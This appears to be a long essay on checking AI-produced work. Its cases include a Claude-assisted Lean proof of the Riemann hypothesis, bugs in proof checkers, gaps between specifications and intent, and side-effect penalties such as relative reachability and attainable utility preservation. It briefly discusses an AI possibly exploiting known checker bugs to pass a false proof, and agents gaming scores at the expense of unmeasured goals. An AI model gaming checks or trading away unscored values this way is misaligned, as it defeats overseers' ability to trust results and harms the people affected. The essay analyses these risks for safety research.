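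Even measurable research is often hard for outsiders to check. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that automate parts of research, mostly in AI itself. Of these, 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds, which fix a program's chance choices, or the logs needed to reproduce a run. Only 38% reported any method for checking that their findings were new. The last figure is less certain than the others because the people who classified the systems agreed less often about it.

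Code alone doesn't show how many experiments came before the published result. Suppose a new training method has no effect, and each experiment has a 5% chance of making it look useful by luck. An AI system that runs 20 independent experiments has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of at least one apparent success. If it writes a paper about only a successful run, a reviewer could rerun the code with the same seed, get the same number and wrongly conclude that the method works.

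Nine of the systems ran in a closed loop, using the results of one round to choose the next without human input. Ding and colleagues found only one with an externally validated check in its loop, and it predates language-model agents. They also describe ChemCrow, a chemistry system whose developers reported that GPT-4 could not reliably distinguish correct results from flawed ones when evaluating its own work.

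Developers could make experiments much easier to check by publishing the random seeds, the logs and every failed attempt. An argument about how future AI systems will behave has no equivalent records, so reviewers would still have to judge whether it is right.

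## What a machine-checked proof establishes when nobody understands it

A mathematical argument written in Lean is easier to review because a program can check every step. If people can rely on verified results anywhere, it should be in mathematics. In November 2026, they had to decide whether to accept a proof of the field's most famous conjecture even though nobody understood the proof.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

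The Riemann zeta function takes complex numbers as inputs, which have a real and an imaginary part. Mathematicians use its zeros to estimate how often prime numbers occur. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and in 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that every other zero has a real part of exactly 1/2. People claim to have proved this every year (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*), and almost all of them are wrong.

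According to Howlett's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, Claude made progress on a related problem in August 2026 but couldn't prove the Riemann hypothesis. Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, began serious work on the hypothesis with Claude on 6 October. They found the decisive combination of methods on 15 November, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). Five days later, Alpöge published a four-page note and a Lean library of 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. The library also proves the same statement for Dirichlet L-functions, which are close relatives of the zeta function.

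Alpöge published no paper. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that he started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a comparable result in an easier setting. Stepanov's proof uses a calculus technique that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge says he replaced it with a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He admitted in a footnote that he wasn't yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his description of them came from a machine-written summary and "might make zero sense".

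The next day, the communities that maintain Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, certified the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four grounds for "full confidence" in it:

| What could have been wrong | What people did about it |
|---|---|
| The statement might not express the Riemann hypothesis | Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted the version in Mathlib |
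| The code might not compile | Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof |
| The code might prove a different theorem | Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's statement |
| A step might not follow | Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof |

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran many of these checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. He posted the results, the exported proof and instructions for repeating the checks, so nobody has to trust him or Claude. In Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a checker called nanoda accepts the whole proof in 28 minutes, and another, con-leche, accepts it in just over three minutes. A third, lean4lean, hit its step limit on five files but accepted them after he raised the limit.

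The joint statement lists Lean's official kernel among the checkers used on the exported proof. But Sutherland's own run of that kernel on the full export was still unfinished on 22 November, according to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026). The kernel had already accepted all 175,187 files one at a time.

The machine check was a far quicker way to find out whether a long proof is right than expert reading. On the day of Alpöge's release, a Stanford mathematician announced a 900-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that Masullo had shared his work with other mathematicians months earlier, and that they were still working through the draft after the Lean checks had succeeded. TechRadar's *Claude may have cracked a $1 million math problem* reports that several people, with help from AI, have since found potential problems in the draft.

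### What mathematicians still don't understand

James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields Medalist, said he was "super excited" by the proof but noted that no human yet fully understands it. The original code gave readers little help, since only one of its files contained comments. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that volunteers who mapped the code found that the final argument takes up 6.6% of it. The rest builds the tools for that argument, including established theories that nobody had yet written in Lean. The volunteers tried deleting unused code, but this would have removed only about 8%, and the result never compiled.

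On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two rewritten versions, again with Claude's help. One has about 300,000 lines and includes explanations for readers, and the other has about 76,000. Compiling the original took 21 hours on a powerful server, but an ordinary computer can build the new version in one or two. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, checked the compact version the next day with several tools and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Formal proofs are unusually safe to shorten because checkers reject a version with a broken step.

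Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes how Rubinstein has also explained the core argument in 15 steps. The argument constructs objects that are highly divisible but can't be very large. These requirements are in tension because a whole number divisible by 1,000, for example, is either zero or at least 1,000 in size. The proof eventually uses this tension to obtain the estimates that lead to 1/2.

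Knowing this much is not nearly enough to check the details. A 265-page draft of Rubinstein's account, dated 22 November, left several intermediate results without a readable proof. Two other accounts, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, let people follow the argument step by step. But AI did much of the work on them, and by 1 December no independent person had reviewed either in full. Alpöge had added to the confusion by mentioning a written draft of more than 250,000 pages, which he later said was a joke.

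The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis but hasn't decided whether to give Alpöge the money. Its rules require that a proof be published in a qualifying outlet, that at least two years pass after publication, and that mathematicians generally accept it (International Business Times, *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*). The institute's president, Martin Bridson, told BBC News that the rules date from "a pre-AI era". As of December, no journal had published a complete account that people could read (International Business Times, *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

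### Bugs in the checkers

A proof checker is a program and can have bugs. In July 2026, two checkers accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Mathematicians believe the conjecture is true, but nobody has proved it.

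The blog skybrian-links describes what appears to be this case. Lean's official kernel and nanoda had unrelated bugs, and the false proof relied on both. Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug a week before anyone reported the one in Lean, so only an old version of nanoda accepted the proof. One participant thought the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the AI model involved had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

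This weakens the usual argument for having several checkers. Suppose each of three checkers has a 5% chance of containing some bug that would let a false proof through, independently of the others. The chance that all three have one is

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 1/8,000

An author who makes an honest mistake is even safer than this figure suggests, because the mistake would have to trigger all three bugs by accident. But someone who searches for bugs, or an AI system that can find them in software, may be able to combine them in a single proof, even if no two checkers share one. Independent checkers are still useful, since each one adds another bug that an attacker has to find. Lean runs a public site where anyone can submit a checker, because disagreements between checkers reveal bugs.

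The Riemann proof had stronger protection. Two of its checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof if set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is sound. If it were unsound, most of mathematics would be in doubt too. People also have to trust the computers that ran the checkers, though a hardware fault is unlikely to have produced the same wrong answer in so many separate runs.

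Malicious code is another risk, because a Lean file can run commands while it compiles. The communities therefore ran the checkers on an export, which records the proof's logical steps and can't run anything.

### What the proof assumes and what it proves

A checker can confirm that a conclusion follows from its assumptions even if the assumptions are false. Anyone could "prove" the Riemann hypothesis in one line by adding it as an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof. Lean can list the axioms that a theorem depends on, and it counts an unfinished step as an axiom. Sutherland found only the three axioms that mathematicians routinely use in Lean.

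Accepting a later result requires more trust. On 29 November, Axiom Math announced that it had extended Alpöge's method to a wider family of zeta functions. An independent check confirmed that the code compiles, but the code relies on three extra axioms that stand for theorems from the literature. Someone still has to confirm that each axiom matches its theorem.

People also have to read the statement that the code proves. For the Riemann hypothesis, it is short:

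For every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ 1 and s is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is 1/2.

The zeta function has no value at 1, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns it a value there. The condition s ≠ 1 excludes that point from the statement.

Mathlib already contained this statement when Alpöge began, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have adjusted it to suit the proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that produced it. Sutherland also tested whether the proof could be used to derive other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis, since a badly worded version of the hypothesis would probably fail to imply them.

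Most new results don't come with a statement that experts wrote in advance. The author, or the AI system that found the proof, has to define whatever Mathlib lacks. A measurement of one Lean release in August 2026 found that a person needed to read only 0.263% of it to know what it proved, because the kernel could check the rest. But that part contained 218 definitions written for the project itself.

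A definition can look right and still be wrong. Suppose a project defines the energy of a fluid as an integral, which adds up the energy at every point. Mathlib assigns zero to an integral that doesn't converge, so a fluid with infinite energy would count as having zero energy unless the definition excluded such fluids. A theorem about fluids with limited energy might be true only because of this convention, and every checker would accept it.

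If each of the 218 definitions had an independent 0.5% chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be

1 − 0.995^218 ≈ 66%

The 0.5% is only an illustration, and an error in a definition doesn't always make the theorem worthless. But the share of the code that people have to read is a poor guide to how hard it is to check. It takes an expert to notice that a definition of energy goes wrong for integrals that don't converge. The difficulty is worse for software, where people may not know everything the program is supposed to do.

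### When the paper and the Lean code differ

Most mathematicians will learn about a result from a paper and may assume that the Lean code proves the theorem as the paper states it. OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, shows why someone has to check that the two match. Another of the Clay Institute's prize problems is to determine whether a smooth flow can break down under these equations. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved a version in which an outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI had written its results out fully in Lean, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026).

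Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen compared the paper with the code and found that the paper has four derivatives where the Lean version has five. A derivative measures how fast something changes, and a function with more derivatives is smoother. The Lean version is weaker if it assumes five derivatives, because it then applies to fewer functions, but stronger if it concludes that a solution has five, because it then establishes that the solution is smoother.

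Both versions may be true, so the mismatch doesn't refute OpenAI's result. But the kernel checked only the version with five derivatives. A reader who wants to rely on the version with four needs either an argument that derives it from the checked version or a separate proof.

It takes some understanding to see whether such a difference matters. A program can compare two Lean statements symbol by symbol, as the communities did for the Riemann hypothesis, but it can't compare a Lean statement with an English one this way. According to UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, in December people still hadn't verified the Navier–Stokes proof in a way that inspired as much confidence as the work on Riemann. Alpöge avoided a mismatch by not publishing a paper, but people who write readable accounts of his proof will have to make sure their accounts match the code.

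### A disproof that people rewrote

OpenAI's disproof of Erdős's conjecture about points one unit apart took the opposite route, since nine mathematicians rewrote it for human readers straight away. Nine points in a three-by-three grid give 12 pairs at that distance. Erdős conjectured that the number of such pairs among n points can't grow much faster than n itself. More precisely, for any ε > 0, however small, and for large enough n,

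number of pairs ≤ n^(1 + ε)

To disprove this, the model had to find, for some fixed ε, arrangements of more and more points whose number of pairs exceeds the limit. Once people understand how the arrangements work, they can ask how many more pairs a better one might produce, or whether the idea also works in three dimensions. They can also notice if the argument solves a slightly different problem, and judge a Lean translation, such as the automated one with placeholders for proofs.

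A proof that people can follow is better than one that only machines can follow, but producing one takes a lot of expert time. In October, OpenAI released 706 significant results at once. Assigning nine mathematicians to each would mean filling 6,354 places, many in narrow fields with few experts. For most of these results, a formal proof may be the only thorough check for years. If so, it makes sense for people to check the statements first and save full explanations for the results others most want to build on.

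### Whether such a proof gives knowledge

Since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four colour theorem, philosophers have argued about proofs that nobody can read. The theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Appel and Haken reduced the problem to well over a thousand cases and had a computer check them, because checking them by hand would have taken far too long.

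The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that accepting the computer-assisted proof of the four colour theorem changed the idea of proof. Until then, a mathematician could in principle go through a proof from beginning to end. Tymoczko imagined a community of Martians with a brilliant mathematician called Simon, who at first publishes ordinary proofs. Later Simon writes that a proof is too long to include but that he has checked it himself, and the Martians come to accept "Simon says" as a justification. Tymoczko thought people had better reasons to trust computers than the Martians had to trust Simon. But those reasons come from experience of how computers behave, so he concluded that knowledge of the theorem rests partly on an experiment.

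Mathematicians already relied on one another's word to some extent. The proof that classifies the finite simple groups, the building blocks of symmetry, was written by about a hundred people and runs to many thousands of pages, and hardly anyone has read it all. In the same year as Tymoczko's paper, the computer scientists De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process, in which colleagues read it, use it and teach it. They said that for almost all theorems, nobody had written out a full formal deduction or ever would. *Papers with computer-checked proofs* (Bernstein, 2025) quotes this remark and presents case studies in which writing a formal deduction was often practical.

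The formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis came before anyone had read or taught it, but there was still a social process. Number theorists had examined the statement, programmers had written rival checkers, and dozens of people compiled the code on their own machines, although nobody had followed the argument.

Eamon Duede and Kevin Davey argue in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* that a machine-checked proof can give people mathematical knowledge. Appel and Haken's program could give people ordinary mathematical knowledge because it automated reasoning they already used. A language model's output alone can't do this, because nobody can tell whether it comes from sound reasoning. But if a checker that automates human proof-checking accepts the model's proof, people can gain the same kind of knowledge from it, even if the model is opaque and the proof is too long to survey.

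This is a good account of the Riemann case. Claude's reliability no longer matters, because people can rely on the checkers and the axioms instead, and many people understand those. Experience still plays a part, since people learned from the Collatz episode which versions of the checkers to trust. Tymoczko was right that the evidence is partly empirical, but that doesn't make it weak. An expert who reads a 900-page proof also relies on the empirical fact that careful experts tend to notice mistakes.

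People can use a great deal of this knowledge without any understanding of the proof. Large parts of number theory assume the Riemann hypothesis or its generalised form. One example is a test for whether a number n is prime, which tries out whole numbers a up to

2 × (ln n)²

If n isn't prime, testing at least one of these values of a will reveal it, but mathematicians could guarantee this only by assuming the generalised hypothesis. For a number with a hundred digits, testing about 106,000 values is now enough to be certain. Computers already had other ways to test for primes, so little will change in practice. But anyone using the guarantee needs to know only that the hypothesis is true.

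The mathematician William Thurston thought that mathematicians most wanted understanding, which they don't get just from knowing that a theorem is true. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), he attributed the controversy over the four colour theorem mainly to people's desire to understand why it was true, rather than to doubts about whether it was. In the 1970s, he had proved theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers, so quickly that other mathematicians began to leave the field. He came to think that he had given them answers when they wanted ways of thinking they could use themselves.

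By understanding the Riemann proof, mathematicians would also learn how far it extends. In 1936, Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn described functions that share an important symmetry with the zeta function but have zeros off the line where Riemann expected the zeta function's to be. The hypothesis is false for these functions, so at least one step of Alpöge's proof must fail for them. Someone who understood the proof could find that step and explain which property of the zeta function it needs. The checkers' verdict on the original proof doesn't identify the step or the property.

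## Side effects and the gap between a specification and what people want

The Riemann hypothesis can be stated fully in one sentence, and a proof of it changes nothing outside mathematics. But most work that people give to AI systems has wider effects, including some that the specification doesn't cover. A check against the specification will pass whether those effects are harmless or terrible.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard example of a side effect. A designer rewards a robot for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water is in the way. Going around the vase takes longer, so the robot will probably knock it over. The designer can subtract points for broken vases, but the robot could also short out a socket or damage the walls, and nobody can list every accident in advance.

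A side effect is a change that the work causes but the specification neither requires nor forbids. Some are welcome, but Amodei and colleagues expect side effects in general to be bad on average, because people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. Even without a bad motive, a robot whose score ignores a vase has reason to break it if doing so saves any time.

### How a specification falls short

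The hospital's new dose calculator could meet its specification and still harm a patient in several ways. For example, the specification may leave out an important requirement. The staff specified which doses the program may print, but not that it must leave the patient's record alone. If the program saves time by storing intermediate results in the record's notes field, it may erase the allergy warnings even though every dose is correct.

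Someone may also have written a requirement wrongly. For example, a rule that limits the size of each painkiller dose will allow six doses in a day, even if the danger comes from the daily total.

The world model can also leave out part of the world. The proof for the drug pump used the right requirement, but its guarantee didn't hold for a patient with failing kidneys, who clears the drug more slowly than in the model.

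*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) describes an objective that is "poorly or incompletely defined" as a standard case of misalignment. This description covers wrong and missing requirements, but an AI's model of the world can be incomplete even when its objective is perfect. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) consider such gaps in the model inevitable in complex settings, whether people write the model or a machine learns it.

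These failures need different remedies. A careful reader can find a wrong requirement in the specification, but a missing one isn't there to read. To find out that the pump's model is wrong, someone has to know about kidneys or measure patients.

In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a popular software-testing tool called Hypothesis, describes a chain with four parts. People start with properties that should always or never hold. A specification describes what the system does, an implementation carries that out, and people care about what happens in reality. There is a gap between each part and the next, and a proof that a program meets its specification closes only the gap between specification and implementation.

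### Why optimisation widens the gap

A requirement missing from a specification may do no harm for years if nothing acts against it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models what happens when something does. In the model, L numbers describe the world. Each measures something a person cares about and always wants more of, but resources are limited. The person gives a robot a score that counts only J of the numbers, where J is less than L, and the robot keeps raising that score as far as it can.

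If the robot settles into a final state, every quantity the score leaves out will be at its lowest possible value. The proof is that if one were still above its minimum, the robot could raise the score by moving a little from it to a quantity the score includes, so the robot would not yet have settled.

For example, a hospital pharmacy might have 16 hours of staff time a day to split between filling prescriptions, managing stock, advising patients and training junior staff. Each job is worth the square root of the hours it gets, so each extra hour adds less than the one before. An equal split gives each of the four jobs four hours, for a total value of 4 × √4 = 8. The hospital asks an AI system to plan the rota but scores it only on prescriptions and stock.

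| Hours for each scored job | Hours for each unscored job | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4.00 | 8.00 |
| 5 | 3 | 4.47 | 7.94 |
| 6 | 2 | 4.90 | 7.73 |
| 7 | 1 | 5.29 | 7.29 |
| 8 | 0 | 5.66 | 5.66 |

The score rises at every step, so a manager who watched only the score would see steady progress. Taking the first hour from each unscored job lowers the true value by only 0.06, but taking the last hour lowers it by 1.63. A weak planner that found only the first improvement would therefore do almost no harm, while a better planner would take every hour from the unscored jobs.

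Optimising the score can even raise the true value at first. If the pharmacy had started with one hour for each scored job and seven for each of the others, the true value would have risen from 7.29 to 8 before falling to 5.66. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own example, a service that recommends content, follows the same pattern. The service's value depends on advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and the well-being of its community. Whichever two of these its designers put in the score, optimising the score for long enough makes the service less valuable than at the start.

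In the pharmacy, the loss stops at 5.66 because no job can get fewer than zero hours. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem covers cases where the loss can be much larger. For any level of value, however bad, pushing the score to its limit will bring the person down to that level or below it if the minimum for a neglected number is low enough. This holds for every optimisation method, provided that any sufficiently large change to the world is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns like those in the pharmacy help to satisfy this condition.

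The theorem also assumes that everything people value competes for the same limited resources. If doing something to the vase can't raise the robot's score, the robot has no reason to touch it. Omitting a requirement is therefore most dangerous when ignoring it would save the system time, money or effort.

### Verified programs that failed outside their proofs

Formally verified software is a good place to see how much these gaps matter in practice, since the faults that remain should lie outside what the proof covers. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of data on several computers. They found 16 bugs:

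| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code that connects the verified program to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi assumed that one read from the network returns a whole request, and crashed when it returned part of one |
| Specification and test case | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not require the server to carry out each request only once |
| Verification tools | 3 | When the prover crashed, an IronFleet tool reported that the program had passed |

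They found no bugs in the protocols, the rules the computers use to coordinate, although mature unverified systems have many bugs there. The proofs had worked for the parts of the systems they covered.

Most of the connecting-code bugs came from a wrong model of the world. Chapar's proof assumed that the network delivers every message exactly once, but real networks lose and duplicate messages. A duplicate could bring back an old value, so that one user saw the reply to a message while the message itself had vanished.

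IronFleet shows how hard it can be to notice a missing requirement. Its program discarded duplicate requests, but its specification didn't require it to. Fonseca and colleagues switched the feature off by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. In a hospital, a program altered like this could process one order for 5 milligrams of a drug twice. IronFleet's developers answered that they already knew about the omission and that their definition of correctness didn't include this guarantee. Neither side disputed the proof, but they disagreed about what users would expect from it.

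The other bug in that row was a mistake in a requirement. A test in Chapar was meant to confirm that anyone who sees the announcement of a new photograph can also see the photograph, but it checked the announcement twice, so it could never fail.

By 2026, an AI agent could do much of this searching in a weekend. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test of lean-zip, the Lean version of the compression program zlib. The tester removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent, a Claude model, wouldn't know anyone had verified the code. The agent ran the program about 106 million times, mostly on automatically generated inputs, and found no memory errors in the verified code.

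It did find a 156-byte archive that crashed the program. The archive listed its contents as several exabytes of data, and lean-zip tried to reserve that much memory without checking the figure against the size of the file. Nobody had proved anything about the part of the program that reads archives. The missing requirement is easy to state in hindsight, and the ordinary unzip program already meets it.

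The agent also found a fault in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24. 64-bit arithmetic wraps around to zero after 2^64 − 1, so for the largest possible n the runtime reserved only 23 bytes and could then write far more than that into memory. The fault didn't invalidate any theorem, since the kernel that checks proofs is separate, but anyone who runs lean-zip also runs the runtime.

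These results are encouraging for people who rely on proofs. The bugs in the three distributed systems were in components that typically had only a few hundred lines, so reviewers would know where to concentrate. But most of the faults were also easy to recognise once someone had triggered them, because nobody wants a crash. It would be harder to recognise a fault that deletes allergy warnings without crashing the program.

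### Proofs about the physical world

Supporters of Guaranteed Safe AI want proofs about an AI system's effects on the world as well as about its code. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls Hatfield-Dodds's talk and a 2024 essay by Andrew Dickson the two most substantive critiques.

Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that people have no exact symbolic description of the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the computer that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars in 2021. Verification could rule out errors in the computer's design, but not a short circuit or other causes of a failed landing. According to one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for about a fifth of the risk of failure on Mars missions, so flawless software would still leave about four fifths of that risk.

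Biology is much harder. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest proving that the risk of harm from a DNA sequence stays below a set limit. Dickson replies that predicting what a new virus does to people would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. Simulating a body would also require accurate data about its starting state, and a map of one millionth of a human brain already takes up 1.4 petabytes. Even with a proof, someone would have to confirm that the machine in the laboratory matches the one the proof describes.

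Dickson asks for more detail than some safety decisions need. Doctors can show that a drug is dangerous without simulating every cell, and a conservative model can allow for whatever it leaves out. But it is harder to show that a new sequence is safe, because the sequence could do harm in a way nobody has thought of. Hatfield-Dodds objects that a world model only moves the problem, since someone must still show that the model matches reality. He would rather people worked directly on what could go wrong and why.

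A commenter on Dickson's essay points out that to prove a program resists attack, people need to describe the program, but to prove it never damages anything else, they need to describe everything else. For example, a series of ordinary requests might trigger an unknown bug in a database on the other side of the world, and nobody can write a requirement against that particular accident without knowing about the bug.

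Martinez Suñe replies to Dickson that the proposal never promised a failure rate of zero, because a specification can set a limit on the probability of harm. This is a fair correction, but it doesn't resolve the doubts about world models, because a probability calculated from a bad model can also be badly wrong.

Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, replies that people can design new systems to be easy to verify rather than having to verify existing ones, and that engineers already have formal models of materials and circuits. When another commenter pressed him, he said he is focused on protecting infrastructure from attacks by AI, through software without security holes and hardware that doesn't leak secrets. This is far more achievable than proving that DNA is harmless, but it doesn't address most of Dickson's examples.

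ARIA's turn towards cybersecurity fits this narrower aim. ARIA (2025) points out that power grids, water systems and air traffic control now depend on internet connections. It adds that an American defence programme showed a decade ago that verification can make software much more secure. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how anyone could build a sound model of human psychology. We would need such a model to prove that a chatbot never manipulates its users, but not to prove that a grid controller rejects forged commands.

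### Penalties for changing the world

If people can't list everything an AI system should leave alone, they could give it a general reason to leave things alone. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this works in their model, where any gain in the score is also a gain for the person if the robot holds constant every quantity the score leaves out. But the robot would have to know what those quantities are, or use some measure of change that covers them without a list.

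An obvious way to measure a robot's side effects is to compare the world now with the world at the start. Amodei and colleagues explain that a robot penalized for this difference would resist every change, including those that people make. It might stop a nurse from moving a chair. Comparing the world with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing avoids this problem, but "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot that is already carrying a heavy box. The measure also depends on how people describe the world, since a spinning fan can be described as either unchanging or constantly changing.

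Victoria Krakovna and colleagues developed a better measure, relative reachability, in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018). It penalises the agent for making other states of the world harder to reach than they would have been if it had done nothing. The reachability of state y from state x is

R(x, y) = the highest expected value of γ^N that the agent can achieve

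where N is the number of steps it takes to get from x to y, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9 and the agent could push a box back to its old place in five steps, the reachability of the old arrangement is 0.9^5, or 0.59. If the box is stuck in a corner, N is infinite and the reachability is zero. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) includes a test like this, based on the puzzle game Sokoban, in which a player can push boxes but can't pull them.

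Reachability explains what is wrong with breaking a vase, but some harms are reversible. An agent that silences a ward's alarm for the night can switch it back on in one step, so the penalty is small unless the model also tracks what happens to the patients. The penalty also applies to irreversible changes that are the purpose of the work, such as a surgeon removing a tumour. And the agent needs a description of the world detailed enough to include the vase, so the problem of an incomplete model remains.

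Attainable utility preservation, which Alexander Turner and colleagues introduced in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), asks instead how an action would change the agent's ability to pursue other goals. The designer picks N extra goals. For each goal i, Q_i(s, a) is how well the agent could do at that goal if it took action a in state s and then pursued the goal as well as possible. The penalty compares a with a baseline action a0, such as standing still:

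penalty(s, a) = |Q_1(s, a) − Q_1(s, a0)| + … + |Q_N(s, a) − Q_N(s, a0)|

The agent then maximises

R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale

where R is the reward for the task and λ sets how cautious the agent should be. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) gives one natural choice of scale, the total of the Q values under the baseline action.

Suppose the robot has three extra goals and, if it stands still, could score 10, 8 and 6 on them, a total of 24. The second goal involves watering flowers, and after breaking the vase the robot could score only 3 on it. The penalty is the 5 points lost, which is 0.21 when divided by the total. The route through the vase earns a reward of 1, and the route round it earns 0.9 with no penalty. With λ at 1, breaking the vase is worth 0.79, so the robot goes round. With λ at 0.1, breaking it is worth 0.98, so the robot goes straight through.

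The extra goals don't need to reflect what people want. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that even randomly generated goals made agents cautious but still effective in small simulated worlds. Breaking things tends to change many of an agent's abilities at once, so almost any set of goals will include some that the damage makes easier or harder to achieve. The penalty also applies when an action increases the agent's abilities, which discourages the agent from gathering power it doesn't need.

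But the penalty depends on what the agent could do afterwards. A robot that wakes every patient on the ward may keep all its own options, and would then receive no penalty. A useful action with large consequences, such as opening a new clinic, may receive a large one. Someone must also choose λ, and the right value will differ between tasks. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* proposes adjusting λ while the system is in use, which gives a guarantee about the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. That helps with harm people can recognise afterwards, but if nobody connects the missing allergy warnings with the new program, the adjustment can't take them into account.

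### Asking people and searching for missing requirements

Instead of relying on a penalty, an agent could stop and ask whenever its instructions don't cover an action.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model a simple version, in which a person looks at the world at regular intervals and changes the score or switches the robot off. Suppose the pharmacy's rota has reached seven hours for each scored job and one for each of the others. With h hours already on a job, extra time is worth about 1/(2√h) per hour. That is 0.19 for prescriptions and 0.5 for training, so the manager should change the score to reward training and advice. If she keeps updating the score this way, she can bring the rota back towards an equal split.

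They prove that regular updates of this kind lead to improvement, but only if the robot wastes nothing, changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react, and leaves people able to change the score. If the robot can be wasteful, it might destroy something valuable for a trivial gain, so the only safe choice is to switch it off at once.

The manager in this model also sees everything that matters and knows how much she cares about it. Real overseers may not notice that training has stopped until the junior staff start making mistakes. A system that has to ask before acting needs to recognise which of its actions might matter to someone. If it asks about every file it touches, its supervisor will soon start clicking "allow" without reading the requests.

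Other software can help find what a specification lacks. After finding the gap in IronFleet, Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that disables random parts of a program and runs the verification again. If the weakened program still passes, the specification doesn't require what the disabled part did. The tool needed an average of 18 attempts to expose the duplicate-request problem in one function and 8,015 in another. The hospital could test its dose calculator's specification the same way. If the proof still succeeds after someone deletes the adjustment for kidney function, the staff need to add a requirement for it.

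This method finds only requirements that the program already meets. If neither the program nor the specification protects the allergy warnings, the method has nothing to disable and misses the requirement. An AI system that knows about hospitals could suggest such a requirement directly, and the lean-zip test shows that an agent can find a missing one by attacking a program. ARIA now hopes to use fleets of AI agents to model and verify critical systems. The agent recognised the missing requirement in lean-zip because the program crashed, but when an AI system proposes that a rota must leave time for training, a person still has to decide whether this matters more than faster prescriptions.

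### What understanding the plan would reveal

Understanding can reveal a side effect that the tests don't cover. The pharmacy's score doesn't measure training, but anyone who reads the rota will see that it includes none. A programmer who follows the dose calculator's code will see that it writes to the notes field, while a comparison of 20,000 doses would show only that the doses are right. In both cases the harmful step is in the plan, and the reader knows enough about hospitals to object to it.

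Knowing the plan is less useful without knowing its surroundings. Verdi's developers knew their program well but still assumed that a request always arrives in one piece. Fonseca and colleagues found bugs partly by reading code to identify each system's assumptions, then testing whether they were true. Even they write that the gap in IronFleet's specification wasn't obvious to them at first. In the example of the database with an unknown bug, someone could understand every request the program sends and see nothing wrong, because each one is ordinary.

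When people can't follow a piece of work in full, an overseer may need to understand only part of the plan. She could ask for a list of everything the work changes, such as the files it writes, the computers it contacts and the staff hours it moves. She could also have ordinary software record the same things independently while the program runs on copies of real data. A pharmacist who can't follow the new calculator's mathematics can still see that it writes to patients' notes, and refuse to approve it until someone explains why.

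## What happens when a system learns to pass the test

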